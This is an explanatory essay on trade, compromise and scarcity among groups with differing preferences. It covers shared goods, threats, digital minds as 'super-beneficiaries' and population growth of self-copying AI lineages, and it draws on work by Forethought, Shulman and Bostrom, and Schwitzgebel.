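Two groups with linear preferences usually gain less from trading with each other. Suppose one group wants bliss, the other wants wisdom, and each controls half of all resources. If they could build a society that was 90% as good as possible by both standards, building it everywhere would raise each group's score from 50% to 90%. If the best compromise scored only 40% by each standard, they would do better keeping their halves separate. Even a perfect compromise could only double what each group gets.

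Similar values can leave less room for compromise than dissimilar ones. Two people who each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

### Wishes that everyone shares

People with linear preferences can gain far more if they also share a wish. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values. They also all value flourishing civilisations anywhere, but only a thousandth as much.

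Here, a galaxy full of one's own simulations has a value of 1. If everyone acts alone, each person chooses simulations and gets 1. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. A benefactor who divided the galaxies equally and left people to act separately would miss this gain.

However, each person would do slightly better by breaking the agreement while the others kept it, getting 999.999 from their civilisations and 1 from the simulations, for a total of 1,000.999. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would remove this temptation, but one stubborn person could block it. If signatures from 90% of people were enough, people would again be tempted to let others contribute. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people to pay for goods they vote for.

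This result depends on people responding to how much good their money does. Forethought notes that people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their spending to shared causes, however effective those causes are. If people would still do this after reflection, an agreement that multiplied the effect of every dollar wouldn't lead them to give more. Cooperation might also make groups better at carrying out shared wishes that harm others, such as a wish to punish wrongdoers excessively.

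### Threats and objections to other people's choices

Threats can take away much of what people gain from trade. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. People who refuse to make threats could lose most of their resources this way, even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

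Threats that people carry out can do great harm, even if they use few resources. Suppose people devote 0.1% of all resources to carrying out threats, and the suffering from each unit is 500 times as bad as the best use of a unit is good. If they use the rest perfectly, the total value is 0.999 − 0.001 × 500 = 0.499, about half of what it would be if they used everything perfectly. Forethought thinks preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort, but isn't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that did so, or that such a system would last.

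People can also lose the gains from trade without threats, because they object to what others do. Suppose the common-sense group dislikes the societies that the utilitarians would build, and loses *d* units of utility if the utilitarians control all the other galaxies. Before trading, the utilitarians control half of those galaxies, and the common-sense group's utility is 0.5 − 0.5*d*. After trading, its utility is 1 − *d*, so it gains 0.5 × (1 − *d*).

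If *d* = 0, the group gains 0.5, as before. If *d* = 0.8, it gains only 0.1, and if *d* is greater than 1, the exchange makes it worse off. The utilitarians might offer to build something less objectionable, but this would reduce their gain. If the common-sense group were a majority and could decide by vote, it might ban the utilitarians' plans. Rules that give less weight to wishes about other people would make the exchange possible again, but this would mean ignoring something the common-sense group really wants.

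### Minds that gain more from each unit

Humans can only live so long and feel so much joy, however many resources they have. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds may not share these limits, and describe nine ways in which such minds could become "super-beneficiaries", individually or as a population. A super-beneficiary is a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing.

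Some of the nine depend on computing. Software can copy itself quickly, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans. Each could also need fewer resources than a human. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Fast hardware might let digital minds think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than we do, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

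Other routes depend on what designers choose to build. Boredom and tolerance make human pleasures fade, but designers could leave these out. They might also make pleasures as intense as the worst pains. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave us stronger pains because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating raises those chances by as much. Designers could also give minds preferences that are very easy to satisfy, or greater capacities for knowledge, friendship and achievement. The human brain is unlikely to be exactly the most efficient size for producing wellbeing. If wellbeing grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most wellbeing, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones would.

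The remaining route is to create minds with extremely strong preferences, which again requires a way to compare the strength of different individuals' preferences. Rules that give every agent's preferences equal influence avoid this comparison, but they might give a digital thermostat as much influence as a complex mind.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think ordinary people might find this split at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the economy so large that even 0.01% would be a fortune.

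This compromise is attractive if human wishes level off. To a person with linear preferences, a split that leaves humans 0.01% is only 0.01% as good as one that gives them everything. If people like those in the survey who wanted as much money as possible still felt that way on reflection, they would see this split as an enormous loss. But they would have to explain why their wish for another galaxy matters more than the lives of the minds who could live there.

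Keeping to the compromise may be harder than agreeing on it. If a government pays everyone the same basic income, and digital minds multiply quickly and have an equal claim to it, the payment will fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead gives everyone the same benefit, most of the money will go to digital minds, because a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. Digital minds might also win every election and change the property laws.

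One response is to give humans special treatment, perhaps on the grounds that communities may favour their own members. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppression, and that an AI who works beside us may be closer to us than a stranger on the other side of the world. Another response is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design later generations. This might work for a long time, but it relies on every generation passing on the commitment.

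### How population growth restores scarcity

Even if everyone alive had modest wishes, population growth could make resources scarce again. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that evolution needs only heritable traits that affect how fast beings reproduce. The first AI system that can copy itself and give its descendants a stable design will start a lineage. If its members reproduce faster than they die, their numbers will grow exponentially, and everyone else, including those with no interest in reproducing, will have to compete with them for resources.

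If a population keeps doubling, more resources would only delay the point when it runs out. A population that fills one star system would need all 10²² reachable star systems after about 73 doublings, and having twice as many systems would allow only one more doubling. If the population doubled every century, it would reach that size in 7,300 years. But nobody could travel more than 7,300 light years in that time, so most of those systems would not yet have been reached, and people near the starting point would run out of room much earlier.

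Schwitzgebel doesn't expect the competition to be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. He accepts that some futures might avoid it, but thinks they would be unstable because a single fast-growing lineage could restart it. Today's falling birth rates are some evidence that wealth can slow population growth, although he suspects they may be temporary. Human birth rates are also weak evidence about AI systems that someone could design to reproduce.

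Limits on creating new beings would directly address this problem. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have 4 units of resources, and Cleo makes three copies of herself. If all six people have equal claims, each gets 2 units. Cleo and her copies then have 8 of the 12 units, and Ben no longer has the 4 he needs to build a clinic. If Cleo may still make copies but must provide for them from her own share, she and her copies get 1 unit each, while Ana and Ben keep 4 each.

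That rule protects Ana and Ben, but it could leave the copies very poor if Cleo made hundreds of them. The bond that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for would-be parents would prevent this. If a decent life needed 1 unit, Cleo could then make at most three copies and keep 1 unit for herself. The copies would need to follow the same rule, or their numbers could start growing again.

Enforcing such limits everywhere could be difficult, especially if some lineages moved away at nearly the speed of light. Anyone who wanted as many happy minds as possible would also see the limits as a serious loss, but they could still use their own share to create such minds and trade for more resources with people who had no use for distant galaxies.
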